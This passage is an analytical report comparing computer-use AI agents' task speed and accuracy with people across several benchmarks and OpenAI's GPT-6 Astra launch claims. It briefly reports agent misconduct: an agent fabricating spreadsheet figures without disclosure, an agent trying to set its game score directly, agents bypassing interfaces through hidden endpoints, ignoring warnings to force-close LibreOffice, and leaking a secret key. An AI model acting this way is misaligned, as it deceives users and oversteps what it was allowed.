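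| Tableau | 16 | 135 | 623 | 28 |
| MiniWord | 48 | 153 | 628 | 41 |
| GIMP, precise movements | 22 | 83 | 702 | 35 |
| LibreOffice, precise movements | 11 | 138 | 633 | 39 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that existing agents take about 5 to 50 times as long as human experts. Their detailed results range more widely, from 3.2 times as long for Qwen3-VL-8B on MiniWord to 71 times for the agent CoAct-1 on precise work in LibreOffice.

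But the existing agents succeeded on no more than 10% of the tasks in any category, so the comparison is mostly between how long agents took to fail and how long experts took to do the work. Many runs ended only when the agent had used all 30 steps. With a limit of 15, those runs would have taken half as long or less, and the agents would have looked about twice as fast without getting any better. Liu and colleagues note that the ratio depends on the limit.

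Their own agent explores an application before it is given any tasks. It opens menus, tries functions one after another and records whether each sequence worked. When a task arrives, a small model writes the whole plan at once instead of planning again at every step. The agent still looks at the screen before each action. If the task needs a function that the agent failed to learn during exploration, it gives up immediately.

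On MiniWord this agent averaged 41 seconds and the experts 48, the only case in the study where an agent was faster. But it completed only 37% of the tasks, and much of its speed came from giving up early. With early stopping switched off, it took 84 seconds. The experts' times also varied widely, with a reported spread of plus or minus 30 seconds. A user who tried the agent first and then did the failed tasks by hand would average 71 seconds per task (41 plus 63% of 48), not counting the time needed to notice the failures, compared with 48 seconds for doing every task by hand.

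*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by timing only the tasks that an agent completed and comparing each agent with a person on the same tasks. The researchers, from Duke University and Amazon, built 2,910 small web tasks around 97 kinds of interface component, such as date pickers, sliders and sortable tables. In one task, the user sees three similar tables and must filter the invoices to late payments in euros, then apply the filters.

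A person performed every task twice, and the researchers kept the shorter recording. These recordings averaged 4.8 seconds and 2.7 steps, or about 1.8 seconds a step, which is well within the keystroke-level model's range for a click. Someone repeating a task has already read the instruction and found the right control, so the baseline probably leaves out some of the time a first-time user would need. Two more people recorded a sample of 278 tasks under the same rules, and the three people's step counts differed from each other by only about 5%.

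Guan and colleagues tested seven models, most of them with four interfaces. Three of the interfaces gave the model a screenshot, either alone, with the accessibility tree, or with numbered marks. The fourth was Browser-Use, an open-source web agent that also gives the model information from the page's code and lets it perform up to four actions per step.

GPT-5.4 mini with numbered marks was the fastest configuration, averaging 14.2 seconds, or 3.7 times as long as the person. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with the accessibility tree averaged 14.5 seconds but had a slightly lower ratio of 3.6, because the tasks it completed also took the person longer. The difference between these two means little, since average times shifted by up to 11 seconds when the researchers repeated some of the runs. The slowest configuration, GPT-5 mini working from screenshots alone, averaged 71.8 seconds, or 21.5 times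 as long as the person.

Gemini 3 Flash in Browser-Use had the highest success rate, 95.2%. It completed 56.1% of all tasks in no more steps than the person took, and 85.3% in no more than twice as many. The 56.1% overstates the agent's efficiency, because each of its steps could contain four actions. The agent took 7.1 times as long as the person.

Extra steps explain only part of the agents' slowness. With the accessibility tree or numbered marks, agents typically took as many steps as the person, yet every configuration with these inputs needed at least 3.6 times as long, mainly because each step was slower. GPT-5 mini working from screenshots took 3.6 times as many steps as the person on average, and slower steps account for the rest of the gap, roughly a factor of six.

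When agents did take extra steps, they were often retrying a movement that people find easy. One task was to drag a meter to 42%. GPT-5.4 mini found the right meter at once, but the bar was only about 100 pixels wide. The agent nudged it back and forth and ran out of steps with the meter at about 28%. People resize a table column in fewer than two steps on average, but agents succeeded at this only 24.4% of the time. Of the failed runs that the researchers analysed, 55.8% ended with the agent repeating an action without making progress.

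### The results as speed ratios

Abhyankar and colleagues mostly counted steps, but they compare agent and human times in one example. An agent took 12 minutes to set two paragraphs to double spacing, which they estimate would take a typical user less than 30 seconds.

| Study | Agent and tasks | Person | Agent | Speed ratio | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abhyankar and colleagues | Line spacing, one task | under 30 s (estimate) | 12 min | about 0.04 at most | single example |
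| Abhyankar and colleagues | 16 agents, all OSWorld tasks | steps only | steps only | none | up to 42.5% |
| Cristescu and colleagues | Simple tasks | 10.7 s | steps only | none | 66.7–84.8% |
| Cristescu and colleagues | Complex tasks | 149.2 s | steps only | none | 9.5–19.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | CoAct-1, precise work in LibreOffice | 11 s | 782 s | 0.01 | 5% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, MiniWord | 48 s | 153 s | 0.31 | 0% |
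| Liu and colleagues | OSExpert agent, precise work in LibreOffice | 11 s | 39 s | 0.28 | 26% |
| Liu and colleagues | OSExpert agent, MiniWord | 48 s | 41 s | 1.17 | 37% |
| Guan and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, accessibility tree | 4.1 s | 14.5 s | 0.28 | 77.7% |
| Guan and colleagues | GPT-5.4 mini, numbered marks | 3.9 s | 14.2 s | 0.27 | 74.7% |
| Guan and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, Browser-Use | 4.6 s | 32.6 s | 0.14 | 95.2% |
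| Guan and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, screenshots only | 3.3 s | 71.8 s | 0.05 | 48.9% |
| Guan and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, screenshots only, hard tasks | 7.1 s | 67.4 s | 0.11 | 65.4% |

Only the *ComponentBench* rows strictly follow the definition of a speed ratio, because they exclude failed runs. The OSExpert agent's ratio of 1.17 is the only value above 1, and it includes the tasks that the agent quickly abandoned.

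### Newer models, ordinary users and failed runs

These studies did not test the best models available in late 2026. The leading agents in the first version of OSWorld-Human completed about 42% of the benchmark's tasks, while the best agents of July 2026 exceeded 85% on the revised edition. The newest models with measured times, including GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, date from early 2026. Guan and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 only on a separate set of 912 hard tasks, and used a later version, Opus 4.8, only to review their explanations of why agents had failed.

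A more capable model isn't necessarily faster. With the accessibility tree, GPT-5.4 completed 81.5% of the *ComponentBench* tasks and took 31.9 seconds per completed task, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini completed 79.1% and took 14.7 seconds. Of the three models that worked from screenshots alone on the hard set, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best success rate, but it took 9.5 times as long as the person. A more capable model can save time by making fewer mistakes but lose it by reasoning for longer before each action. These timings therefore don't establish how fast the models of late 2026 are. The best configuration would have to become 3.6 times as fast to match the person in *ComponentBench*. Chronotope achieved a larger speedup over Agent S3, reducing running time sevenfold without changing the model.

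The test setup may also have hurt the models' performance. Guan and colleagues used the GPT models through OpenAI's general chat interface rather than its computer-use tool, and their main test environment didn't show a mouse pointer. They warn that the results may understate what the models can do with their makers' own tools.

Both timed studies compared agents with people who had rehearsed, which makes the agents look slower than they would beside an occasional user. Kieras estimated that a new user needs about twice as long as an experienced one to delete a file. Doubling the human times would raise the best *ComponentBench* ratios from 0.28 to 0.56, so the agents would still be slower. The OSExpert agent's ratio would rise above 1 on Tableau, on MiniWord and on all but the precise work in LibreOffice, making it faster than the people, but it completed at most 37% of the tasks.

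On OSWorld, the comparison depends even more on which person is chosen. Agent S3 averaged 313 seconds per task with GPT-5 mini. A newcomer who needs three minutes to read the task, find the right menu and do the work would be less than twice as fast as the agent. Someone who already knows a six-click route would need 8 to 15 seconds, at the keystroke-level model's 1.3 to 2.5 seconds per click, and would be 20 to 40 times faster than the agent. *OSWorld-Human* contains such routes but no times for people following them, so these figures are estimates.

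The tasks are also all short. *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 much longer ones, on which a person needs breaks and an agent has to manage a much longer history. The agents in *ComponentBench* worked through the interface as a person would, except for Browser-Use, which had some access to the page's code. The results therefore don't show how an agent that can replace fifty clicks with a script would compare with a person.

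Guan and colleagues left out failed runs, so a weak agent's speed ratio is based mainly on easy tasks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed only 12.6% of the tasks and took 6.5 times as long as the person on those. Gemini 3 Flash in Browser-Use completed 95.2% and took 7.1 times as long, so UI-TARS-1.5-7B looks slightly better by speed ratio alone.

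## GPT-6 Astra and the claim of superhuman speed

The newest models in those timed studies date from early 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI presented the model's computer use as one of its main advances. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, telling reporters that Astra fills out forms and navigates web pages "often at superhuman speed". OpenAI's published timings compare Astra with an earlier model, not with people. Other sources suggest that Astra is slightly faster than a first-time user on short tasks and several times faster than a skilled person on long ones, but that it often fails to finish the long ones.

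### Faster than an ordinary user or an expert

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model can take on many time-consuming tasks "faster than you can". Ari Weinstein, who works on the consumer side of OpenAI's computer-use product, was more specific in a podcast interview that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published in October. According to a Chinese transcript, Z Potentials' *深度｜a16z对谈OpenAI产品负责人* (2026), he said that OpenAI's agents already used a computer faster than an ordinary person and were very close to superhuman speed, by which he meant faster than an expert computer user. The translation may have shifted some of his emphasis.

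A month after Brockman said OpenAI's agents often worked at superhuman speed, they had not quite reached it by Weinstein's definition. Brockman may have been thinking of single operations such as typing, where the claim is easy to defend.

Weinstein also said that speed doesn't always matter, because the user can do something else while the agent works in the background. Speed matters when the user wants to watch the agent or needs its result before continuing. He expects people to hand over most computer work by default once an agent is faster than an expert at all of it.

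The launch demonstrations are weak evidence for these claims. Forlini describes a video in which someone gave a computer spoken instructions as "seamless, albeit staged". According to a footnote on the launch page, the clips are edited excerpts, and the times given for them are the elapsed times of the model's runs. Stating the elapsed time is better practice than speeding up the footage, as Google did with its Gemini demonstrations. But OpenAI chose the tasks and the runs, and the footnote gives no times for people doing the same work.

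### OpenAI's own timings

The main timing on the launch page compares Astra with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on OSWorld 2.0. Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes, so Astra was about 1.9 times as fast. OpenAI says the times come from "latency simulations" but does not describe the method. One way to simulate latency is to multiply the number of tokens a model generates by an assumed time per token, which can give a different result from the time a user would measure.

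OpenAI also reports a 1.9-fold speed-up on Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Only part of that comes from Astra, because the figure also includes an update to Codex, the harness in which OpenAI runs its agents. In the a16z interview, Weinstein said Astra was a little faster on average because it needs fewer reasoning tokens for the same task. His colleague James Sun, who works on the business side, called it much faster.

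More accurate clicking may also save some time by avoiding retries. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests clicking in professional software, OpenAI reports scores of 92.7% for Astra and 76.9% for Sol.

All of these results show progress over an earlier model. Comparing Astra with people requires human times for the same tasks, and OSWorld 2.0 reports some.

### How OSWorld 2.0 tasks work

*OSWorld 2.0* consists of 108 workflows, most of which run across several applications. In one, the agent must submit an expense claim. It reads the reimbursement rules in a PDF, finds the right amounts among receipts, matches them with bank charges, and looks up employee details in an earlier report. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before submitting.

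A small team of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks. They learned the software from tutorials and documentation, and took ideas from online discussions and their own work. Because real websites change and block automated visitors, the team built 31 websites of its own, including imitations of Gmail, Slack and a banking portal. A language model plays the user and can answer questions using a fixed set of facts.

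A task has 27 checkpoints on average. The scoring software checks the final state of the files and applications, so an agent can reach the result in any way. Most checks are ordinary code. A language model judges what code can't easily assess, such as whether an email suits its context, and these judgments account for 11.5% of the total score. Before the team accepted a task, two other people completed it. The team then ran several agents on it to look for loopholes. One route-planning task, for example, gave credit for a driving route when the user had asked for a walking route.

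The paper also reports that two annotators timed each task and recorded an estimate of how long a skilled user would need. The median is about 1.6 hours (96 minutes). Dividing this by OpenAI's figures gives a speed ratio of 2.4 for Astra and 1.3 for Sol.

These ratios are rough. The 96 minutes is a median over all 108 tasks, but OpenAI used only the offline set, the tasks that work without internet access. *RSIAgent* (2026), which tests an agent on the same August release of the benchmark, counts 82 tasks in that set. OpenAI gives no human time for them. The annotators had learned much of the software for the project, so someone who uses it every day might be faster than they estimated. Most importantly, OpenAI's 40 minutes covers both finished and unfinished tasks.

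### Partial credit and finished work

Astra's 72.6% is a partial score. It doesn't mean that the model completed 72.6% of the tasks. *RSIAgent* writes out the two ways of scoring. If task i earns a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, and there are N tasks, then

partial score = 100 × (1/N) Σ sᵢ

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

If an expense claim has 27 equally weighted checkpoints and the agent gets everything right except one account code, the task scores 96% with partial credit but counts as a failure for full completion. An accounts department would probably reject the claim, although correcting it might take only a minute.

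In the June 2026 paper, the best configuration was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with batched actions. It had a partial score of 54.8% but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks, so it averaged about 43% on the tasks it didn't complete. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites* cites a higher figure from the leaderboard that Snorkel AI hosts, where the best agent had fully completed about 31% by late June. Astra came out in September, so neither figure includes it.

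The launch page gives no full-completion score for Astra on OSWorld 2.0. Astra's partial score of 72.6% is compatible with any full-completion rate from zero to 72.6%. If its unfinished tasks also averaged 43%, it completed about 52% of the set. If they averaged 60%, it completed about 32%. The lower estimate is at least as plausible as the higher one, because a stronger model may well get further on the tasks it fails to finish.

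Partial scores can also hide differences between models. With batched actions, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5%, about five points behind Opus 4.8, but Opus fully completed more than one and a half times as many tasks (20.6% to 13.0%). *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that extra computing mostly increases partial progress, and that the last corrections needed to finish a task remain the hard part.

Those corrections increase the time to an accepted result. Suppose Astra works for 40 minutes and a person then completes the missing 27.4% of the task. If the remaining work takes the same share of the usual 96 minutes, the person spends 26 minutes on it. The task then takes 66 minutes, and the speed ratio falls from 2.4 to about 1.5. This excludes the time the person needs to find out which parts are wrong, which may mean opening every receipt again. The agent can still save a lot of labour, because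 the person spends 26 minutes plus checking time instead of 96 minutes.

### Independent timings

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University timed Astra and its competitors themselves in *cua-speedrun*, using identical virtual machines. To reduce the cost, they ran subsets of the benchmarks that preserved the ranking of models, with 52 tasks from OSWorld 2.0 and 50 from the original OSWorld. The table compares their results and OpenAI's with the human medians for the full benchmarks. All scores are partial scores, and the agent times include unfinished tasks.

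| Source and model | Tasks | Score | Agent time | Human median | Rough speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | OSWorld 2.0, offline set | 65.7% | 75 min | 96 min | 1.3 |
| OpenAI, Astra | OSWorld 2.0, offline set | 72.6% | 40 min | 96 min | 2.4 |
| *cua-speedrun*, Astra, extra-high effort | 52 OSWorld 2.0 tasks | 76.9% | 20.6 min | 96 min | 4.7 |
| *cua-speedrun*, Astra, high effort | 52 OSWorld 2.0 tasks | 75.0% | 15.2 min | 96 min | 6.3 |
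| *cua-speedrun*, Astra, low effort | 50 OSWorld tasks | 90.8% | 89.5 s | 112 s | 1.3 |

On the long tasks, the Carnegie Mellon researchers measured much shorter times than OpenAI had simulated, with slightly higher scores. The two sets of tasks differ, and the harness and the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts, may differ too. Still, the independent result suggests that OpenAI didn't exaggerate Astra's speed on long work. At each of its four effort settings, Astra was both faster and more accurate on the researchers' long tasks than every configuration of the other seven models tested, which did not include Sol.

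On the short tasks, by contrast, Astra took an average of 89.5 seconds, a little less than the human median of 112 seconds. That median, which *OS-Omni* also uses as a reference, comes from the first-time student users in the original OSWorld study. The result fits Weinstein's claim about ordinary people, but the margin is small, and the comparison is between an average over 50 tasks and a median over 369. A few slow runs can raise an average a lot, so comparing medians might favour Astra more.

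Astra's speed relative to an expert's can only be estimated. At low effort it averaged 19.1 actions per task, sent in about six batches. Using the keystroke-level model's figures for a click, an expert who knew the same route would need 1.3 to 2.5 seconds per action. Adding the earlier worked example's 0.7 seconds of software response time to each action gives 38 to 61 seconds per task, so Astra would take about 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as the expert. The gap would shrink or even reverse on tasks with a lot of typing, because a whole typed string counts as one action. It would grow if the expert knew a shorter route. On this estimate, Weinstein's "close to an expert" is optimistic for short tasks but not absurd.

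Astra's speed advantage over Sol is also smaller on short tasks. Astra took 90 seconds to Sol's 100 at low effort, and 90 to Sol's 121 at medium effort. At extra-high effort Astra was slower, taking 127 seconds to Sol's 108. Astra improved more on accuracy than on speed in these tasks, scoring 10 to 25 percentage points higher than Sol at each setting.

Competing models also came close to Astra's results. Claude Opus 5 at low effort scored 87.6% and averaged 86 seconds, slightly less than Astra. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash matched Astra's best score of 91.6% in the same 127 seconds, at $0.11 per task compared with Astra's $0.71. In the a16z interview, Weinstein called OpenAI's computer-use product the fastest, cheapest and most reliable. *cua-speedrun* does not clearly support any of these claims for short tasks that require high accuracy.

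Most of Astra's average of 89.5 seconds per task goes into the model's work. The test environment accounts for 13.8 seconds, including the fixed waits after each action. OpenAI sells a fast mode that runs the model at up to twice the speed for twice the price. If that mode halved everything except the environment's share, the average task would take about 52 seconds, a little under half the students' median.

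Speeding up the environment made Astra slower at completing tasks. The researchers built a system that returns a screenshot within 28 milliseconds of an action, compared with 2.5 seconds or more in the usual setups. This cut the environment's processing time to 0.3 seconds per task, but the average task time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. Astra often received a screenshot before the application had reacted. In one run it opened the "Save As" dialog, got a screenshot without the dialog, and took 5.8 seconds to request another. A person would have waited a moment. The researchers think that models haven't learned to pause for the right length of time because their training didn't include such fast environments.

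Batching several actions into one model response helped more. When the researchers allowed Astra only one action per response at extra-high effort, its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds, while its score stayed the same. Astra's choice of method also affected its speed. When cleaning up a column of film titles in a spreadsheet, it took 97 seconds in one run, where it entered formulas row by row, and 40 seconds in another, where it filled the whole range with a single formula.

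### How small errors add up

Weinstein said that Astra's main improvements were in details, including reliability. He compared the change to the difference between 99% and 97%, which is hard to notice but important. If the percentages refer to whole tasks, the less reliable agent fails three times as often. If they refer to single steps, the difference grows with the length of the task.

If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failed step ruins the task, the probability of completing an n-step task is pⁿ.

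| Steps in the task | Success at 99% per step | Success at 97% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 74% |
| 50 | 61% | 22% |
| 150 | 22% | 1% |

Fifty steps is a realistic length. In *cua-speedrun*, Astra at high effort averaged 51 batches of actions per OSWorld 2.0 task, containing 149 actions in total. If each action could fail separately, the last row would apply, and an agent would need to get about 99.5% of its actions right to complete half of all 150-action tasks.

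Real agents can do better than the table because they can notice mistakes and repair them. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors, the probability of success becomes

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

An agent that gets 97% of its steps right completes 22% of 50-step tasks if it never corrects itself, 47% if it repairs half its errors, and 86% if it repairs nine out of ten. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right but never corrects itself completes 61%. For long tasks, the ability to recover from errors can therefore matter more than a small gain in accuracy.

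Recovery takes time, however, and an agent that reasons too little can lose more time on failed attempts than it saves. *cua-speedrun* found this with an older model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, on short tasks. At low effort, the model averaged 492 seconds per task and scored 33.6%. It kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations. At medium effort, it generated more than twice as many tokens but took only 268 seconds per task and scored 57.6%.

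In *OSWorld 2.0*, recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of each model's activity. Some agents noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway. In a purchasing task, a chat message changed the approval rules while the agent was reading another request, and a later message changed the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents often kept to their original decisions, and checking their clicks would not have shown them that their information was out of date.

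Agents also fully completed a smaller share of longer tasks, as the formula predicts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the models in that comparison completed a longer one. But length isn't the only cause of failure, since 44% of the tasks that people could do in under half an hour were still hard for agents. In one, a pop-up window on a travel site kept moving. The agent found the close button in its screenshot, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked. The delay caused this error, so a faster agent would have been more likely to succeed.

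The assumption of independent errors also fails in another way. *cua-speedrun* ran Astra at low effort five times on the same 50 short tasks, and Astra fully completed 87.2% of them on average. It completed 42 tasks every time and failed six every time, and only two had mixed results. If every task had the same 87.2% chance of success in each run, about 25 would succeed all five times, and almost certainly none would fail all five.

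Astra therefore failed mostly on particular tasks that it couldn't do, or whose automatic checks rejected its solution, and rarely because of random slips. Running a task again hardly helps with such failures. Counting a task as solved if any of the five runs succeeded raised the completion rate only to 88.0%. This consistency is useful to someone who gives an agent the same kind of job every week, because a few trial runs can show whether the agent can do it. It is less helpful for one-off tasks, where the user has no earlier results to go by.

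Some errors can't be repaired. *OSWorld 2.0* describes an agent that uploaded a project to a shared code repository along with a secret access key. Another agent ignored warnings about recovering unsaved documents and repeatedly shut down LibreOffice to continue. Agents also bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the 216 runs examined for this behaviour, for instance by reading an application's hidden data through the browser. These shortcuts can save time, but a user who cares about the side effects may not accept the result.

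Astra appears to cause fewer such problems than its predecessor, Sol. On an internal safety benchmark for computer use, where a lower score is better, OpenAI reports 2.4% for Astra and 22.0% for Sol. With an automatic reviewer checking their actions, the scores fell to 1.8% for Astra and 4.3% for Sol.

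## Agents that write code instead of clicking

Astra cleaned up a spreadsheet column in less than half the time when it used a single formula instead of working row by row. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, found a similar effect on whole office tasks when they compared freelancers with agents that did nearly all their work by writing code. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. By contrast, on the small web tasks in *ComponentBench*, even the fastest clicking agents took about 3.6 times as long as a person.

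### Sixteen office tasks

Wang and colleagues used O*NET, a US database of occupations and the work people do in them, to identify 287 occupations that involve computer work. They sorted the work by skill and excluded communication and decision-making because they wanted to study agents working alone. The remaining skills were data analysis, engineering, computation and administration, writing, and design.

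Wang and colleagues chose 16 tasks to cover these skills. The tasks include checking attendance records, matching invoices, repairing a software developer's setup, writing a job description and designing a company's landing page. Fourteen come from TheAgentCompany, an earlier benchmark that imitates a software company. The researchers consider the set representative of 71.9% of the occupations' daily work, but two writing tasks and two design tasks are too few to support broad conclusions about writing or design.

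Three people did each task. The researchers hired them on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and required a relevant education and a current job in the field. The freelancers could use any software, including AI. The researchers compared them with ChatGPT's agent, the commercial agent Manus, and the open-source coding agent OpenHands, which ran once with GPT-4o and once with Claude Sonnet 4.

A recording tool logged the people's screens, mouse movements and keystrokes. It recorded every keystroke and every turn of the scroll wheel as a separate action, so the researchers merged consecutive ones. This cut the average human recording from 5,831 actions to 981. OpenHands supplied complete logs. For ChatGPT and Manus, the researchers had to infer the actions from the screenshots and explanations the products display, and could time them only to the nearest minute or so.

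Software then divided each recording into segments, and a language model merged neighbouring segments in which the worker was using the same program. This produced a workflow, a list of steps with goals such as "clean the data", each divided into smaller steps. The researchers could then match the steps in a person's workflow with those in an agent's.

The paper's main text reports that people and agents shared 83.0% of their large steps, nearly always in the same order. The appendix gives 74.6% for all pairs, and 84.4% for agents that reached the end compared with people who worked without AI. People and agents differed in the tools they used. Agents used programs in 93.8% of cases, and the exceptions were runs that got stuck while looking for files. Agents' smaller steps matched those of people who also wrote programs 34.9% of the time, and those of everyone else 7.1% of the time.

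### How a script saves time

To make the landing page, for example, people browsed design templates and moved elements around on a canvas one after another. OpenHands with Claude wrote a single file in HTML, the text format of web pages, that set the wording, colours and position of everything at once. OpenHands with GPT-4o wrote a Python program that drew the page as a picture, and the result looked less like a website.

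On the tasks that both completed, agents took 96.4% fewer actions than people, or about one action for every 28. They needed 11.7% of the time people did, so their average action took more than three times as long. The agents were faster only because they took fewer actions, as writing one script can replace a great many quicker steps.

A script can also avoid the ceiling on clicking, which exists because the software has to respond to every click. If a person needs t seconds for each of n items, and an agent needs w seconds to write a script that then takes r seconds per item, then

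speed ratio = n × t / (w + n × r)

For a single item, the writing time w dominates. As n grows, the ratio approaches t/r, which can be enormous.

The AI company Yutori gives the example of renaming 100 holiday photos. Renaming each photo by hand takes a right-click, a click on "Rename", a new name and the Enter key. According to the keystroke-level model, a typical user needs about 8.7 seconds to enter an 18-character name this way. The table adds 0.7 seconds of software response per action, as assumed earlier, and assumes that a script takes 10 seconds to write. For the clicking agent, it uses 3.6 seconds per step, the average that Yutori (2026) measured for its browser model Navigator n1.

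| Method | One photo | 100 photos | Speed ratio for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by hand | 11.5 s | 19 min | 1 |
| Agent that clicks | 14.4 s | 24 min | 0.8 |
| Script that does the clicking | 12.8 s | 4.8 min | 4 |
| Script that renames the files directly | 10 s | 12 s | 96 |

An agent that clicks more slowly than a person can thus finish the whole job almost a hundred times faster. The ratio also depends on the person's method. Many file managers can rename a whole selection at once, and someone who knew this might finish in half a minute, which would reduce the ratio from 96 to 2.5.

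The first script still goes through the interface, as does the code-based method that OpenAI recommends for computer use with Astra. One call can contain loops and conditions, so the model doesn't have to run before every click, but the interface still limits the speed. Only code that works directly on the files or data avoids that limit.

Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) offers a rare comparison of the same model with and without code. Navigator n1.5 can run JavaScript inside a web page, for instance to fill in several fields in one step. It completed a form of several pages in one minute with these tools and two minutes without them. In another demonstration, the tools reduced the number of steps needed to collect information from a crowded page from 22 to 5. The developer chose both examples, but a doubling of speed on the form is plausible, because it has too few fields for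 a script to save much more.

### What the agents got wrong

The agents in Wang and colleagues' study were much less accurate than the people:

| Skill | People's success rate | Agents' average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 82.3% | 52.1% |
| Engineering | 91.7% | 25.0% |
| Computation and administration | 71.5% | 49.3% |
| Writing | 94.4% | 64.6% |
| Design | 91.7% | 60.6% |
| All tasks | 84.6% | 47.3% |

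Individual agents scored from 34.5% for OpenHands with GPT-4o to 53.0% for Manus. The grading program checks several points in each task, so these scores probably include credit for unfinished work. One agent scored 40.6% on the four data-analysis tasks, which would be impossible if each task were scored only as pass or fail.

Agents often seemed further along than they were. Manus completed 86.4% of the human workflow, but its success rate was far lower. In data analysis, 37.5% of cases contained wrong calculations, probably because agents made false assumptions about the instructions. For example, an agent might group entries by date without being asked to.

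Some agents also made up data. One task required figures from photographed bills, which are easy for a person to read but hard to process with a script. An agent that couldn't read the bills filled a spreadsheet with plausible numbers and didn't mention this even in its written reasoning. Another agent had trouble extracting figures from company reports that the user had supplied as PDFs. It searched the web for such reports instead, which might have given it different versions and would have found nothing useful if the files had been private.

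The agents are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones would presumably make fewer of these mistakes. But the mistakes show a weakness of working in code. A script can fill a thousand cells without anyone seeing the numbers, which a person building the table by hand would see while entering them. The proficient people in the study who wrote programs seemed to know this, and stopped more often to open and check their files.

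### Is 8.5 a fair figure?

Wang and colleagues found that agents took 88.6% less time than people across all tasks, and 88.3% less on tasks that both the person and the agent completed. The agents were therefore not fast mainly because they gave up early.

The 8.5 is still best read as the gain on work that agents can already do, not on office work in general. Agents disproportionately complete tasks that suit a script, which are also the tasks where a script saves the most time. Tasks such as reading photographed bills drop out when the agent fails, so the ratio leaves out agents' slowness or failure on them.

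Suppose a user tries the agent on every task and does the failed ones by hand. If agents succeed 47.3% of the time and always need 11.7% of the human time, the average task takes 64% as long as it would by hand, a speed ratio of about 1.6. The real ratio would be lower, because the calculation leaves out time spent checking the agent's work and the 47.3% probably includes partial credit.

The human times raise other doubts. They are elapsed times, and the researchers describe merging keystrokes when they cleaned up the recordings but don't mention removing pauses. The times could therefore include reading the task, finding the files of an unfamiliar company and answering the phone. Someone who did the same job every week would be faster. The people charged an average of $24.79 per task, and they had more reason to hurry if that was a fixed fee than if they billed by the hour.

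People also did more than the task required. Two of the three who designed the landing page made it work on phones and tablets, while every agent designed only for laptops. About a quarter of the human workflows involved AI tools, which affected the human times too, though probably not by much. Compared with people who didn't use AI, those who used it for a single step were 24.3% faster, and those who had it do the whole task were 17.7% slower.

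None of this is likely to reverse the result. If half of the recorded human time were overhead, the ratio would still be 4.3. The agents would be no faster than the people only if 88% of the human time were overhead. On tasks that suit a script, I expect the true ratio to be lower than 8.5 but well above 1.

### Does this count as using a computer?

*Computer use is far from solved* (2026), by Steelman Labs, a company that develops computer-use models, argues that the reliance on code hides a weakness: agents "mostly avoid the interface" because they can't use it as well as a person. Its examples come from *OSWorld 2.0*. To book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's source code, found the internal address where the site sends bookings, and sent the reservation there itself. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus bought a train ticket in the same way. In a game-playing task, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to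 set its score to 150 directly.

*OSWorld 2.0* supports the argument only in part. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its activity to code, direct requests and files, so "mostly" is accurate for that model. Opus 4.7 used code and the screen equally, at about 37% of its activity each. Steelman Labs also claims that agents bypassed most tasks instead of solving them as intended, but by the benchmark's own count, only about a third of runs bypassed the visible interface.

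According to Steelman Labs, clicking would be cheaper, faster and more reliable than these workarounds. That may well be true for a single hotel booking, since analyzing a website is a lot of work to save a dozen clicks. But an agent making a hundred bookings would have to find the address only once. The workaround also had an advantage in this task because GPT-5.5 didn't need to hit the close button on the moving pop-up window.

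Steelman Labs says that agents fail where they can't avoid the screen, and cites as evidence WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that require ordinary reactions and mouse control. People succeed more than 95% of the time. The company says that models are far behind, and that larger models and more reasoning don't close the gap, but it gives no model scores. It also has a product to promote, a model that handles fast mouse and keyboard control while another model plans.

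In November 2025 Yutori, which sells web agents, argued that they need to perceive the web as a human would, and its first models only clicked, typed and scrolled. By August 2026 it had added code. *Navigator n2* (2026) presents a 27-billion-parameter model that Yutori trained to choose at each step whether to click, use the command line, call another tool or write a program. Yutori reports a partial score of 65.2% on *OSWorld 2.0* at $1.46 per task. That is cheap, but the announcement gives no completion times, so it doesn't show how fast the model is.

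Agents also need skill in choosing between code and clicking. In *OSWorld 2.0*, MiniMax M3 spent 24% of its activity on unproductive back-and-forth and scored zero on 45% of the tasks. GPT-5.5, which mostly used code, scored zero on 19%. The benchmark's developers warn that they ran each model only once and that wavering may be a result of a model being weaker.

*WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine the screen with code, gives an example of an agent choosing well between the two. Opus 4.7 had to bring 12 desktop settings into line with a policy. It changed a setting in a graphical editor, confirmed from the command line that the change had worked, and then set the remaining ten with commands because that was faster. It returned to the screen to take screenshots as evidence.

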